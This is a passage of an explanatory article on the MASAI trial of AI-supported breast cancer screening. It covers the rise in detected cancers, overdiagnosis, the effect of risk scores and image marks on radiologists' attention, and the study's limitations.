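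Treating a cancer that would never have caused harm hurts the patient for no benefit. Commentators quoted by medwireNews (2023) raised this concern about the extra in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The full trial found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without. Hernström and colleagues point out that the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to progress, did not increase. But among invasive cancers, 33 of the 53 extra cases were of the lowest grade. The next round of screening should help show whether the earlier detection benefits patients, because if it does, there would be fewer advanced cancers to find.

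Other studies also found more cancers with AI, but the increases were smaller than MASAI's 29%. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI differently, one with a single radiologist's reading and the other within double reading. They found 4 to 5% more cancers than double reading without AI. Two non-randomised studies that the European panel cites found increases of 17 and 18%. MASAI's first report gave an increase of 20%, which was not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase grew to 29% because the radiologists were learning to use the AI, although chance could also explain some of the change. All the MASAI readings took place at one centre, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

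### Expecting to find nothing

Reading most images once instead of twice can't by itself find more cancers, so the increase must have come from the visible scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the riskiest cases. The trial gave the AI group all three together, so it can't separate their effects.

The scores may matter because of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when it is rare. The effect could arise in screening, where radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme. Lång and colleagues tried to use the effect by telling radiologists how risky each image was. They expected this to reduce missed cancers among high-risk images and false alarms among low-risk ones.

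The same reasoning implies that radiologists who know the score would miss more cancers among low-risk images. Whether they would still find more cancers overall depends on how the cancers are divided between the two piles. Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists normally find 80% of the cancers in each pile. The 208 they found in the high-risk pile and the 36 in the low-risk pile would then imply totals of 260 and 45. If knowing the score raised detection to 85% in the high-risk pile and lowered it to 70% in the low-risk pile, they would find 13 more cancers among the high-risk images and miss four or five more among the low-risk ones. A less accurate score would leave more cancers in the low-risk pile, and the loss could then exceed the gain.

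MASAI can't show how large either change was, because every radiologist in the AI group saw the scores. The fact-checking experiment directly tested the effect of telling people the base rate. Of the statements that the AI scored below 0.40, 24% were true. People who knew only that 65.4% of all statements were true classified 61% of these low-scoring statements correctly. When the interface gave the 24% figure instead, people classified 73% correctly.

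But higher accuracy doesn't mean people catch more of the rare cases. Someone who answered "false" to every statement in that group would have been right 76% of the time and missed every true one.

### Looking where the marks are

Marks could also draw radiologists' attention away from the rest of the image, just as highlighted words could draw readers' attention away from the rest of an AI's text. MASAI's rule that radiologists first read without marks is a sensible precaution, because they look at the whole image before the marks appear.

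An AI's marks can be in the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* checked an AI's marks on earlier layered X-ray images of the breast from 46 women with interval cancers. The AI marked the right spot in 16 cases and a wrong one in 11. A radiologist who looked only at the marks would have missed the cancer in those 11 women. But the study compared the marks with the tumours after the cancers had been diagnosed, so it doesn't show how radiologists would have responded to the marks.

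Older marking software had a poor record in practice. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and others in which detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after the software was introduced, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection of invasive cancers showed no matching rise. The software also increased false alarms and costs, and its use in screening proved hard to justify.

In MASAI, Lång and colleagues take the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores and marks didn't make radiologists too compliant. Radiologists also recalled only 39% of the women whose examinations the AI flagged as riskiest. This is good evidence that they didn't accept every flag, but only weak evidence about whether they looked less carefully where the AI flagged nothing.

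One possible warning is that radiologists in the AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, than those in the standard group (31 compared with 40). The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23, so the data are compatible with anything from finding about half as many lobular cancers with AI to finding nearly a quarter more. Hernström and colleagues consider whether the AI gives these cancers low scores, but note that an earlier study doesn't support this.
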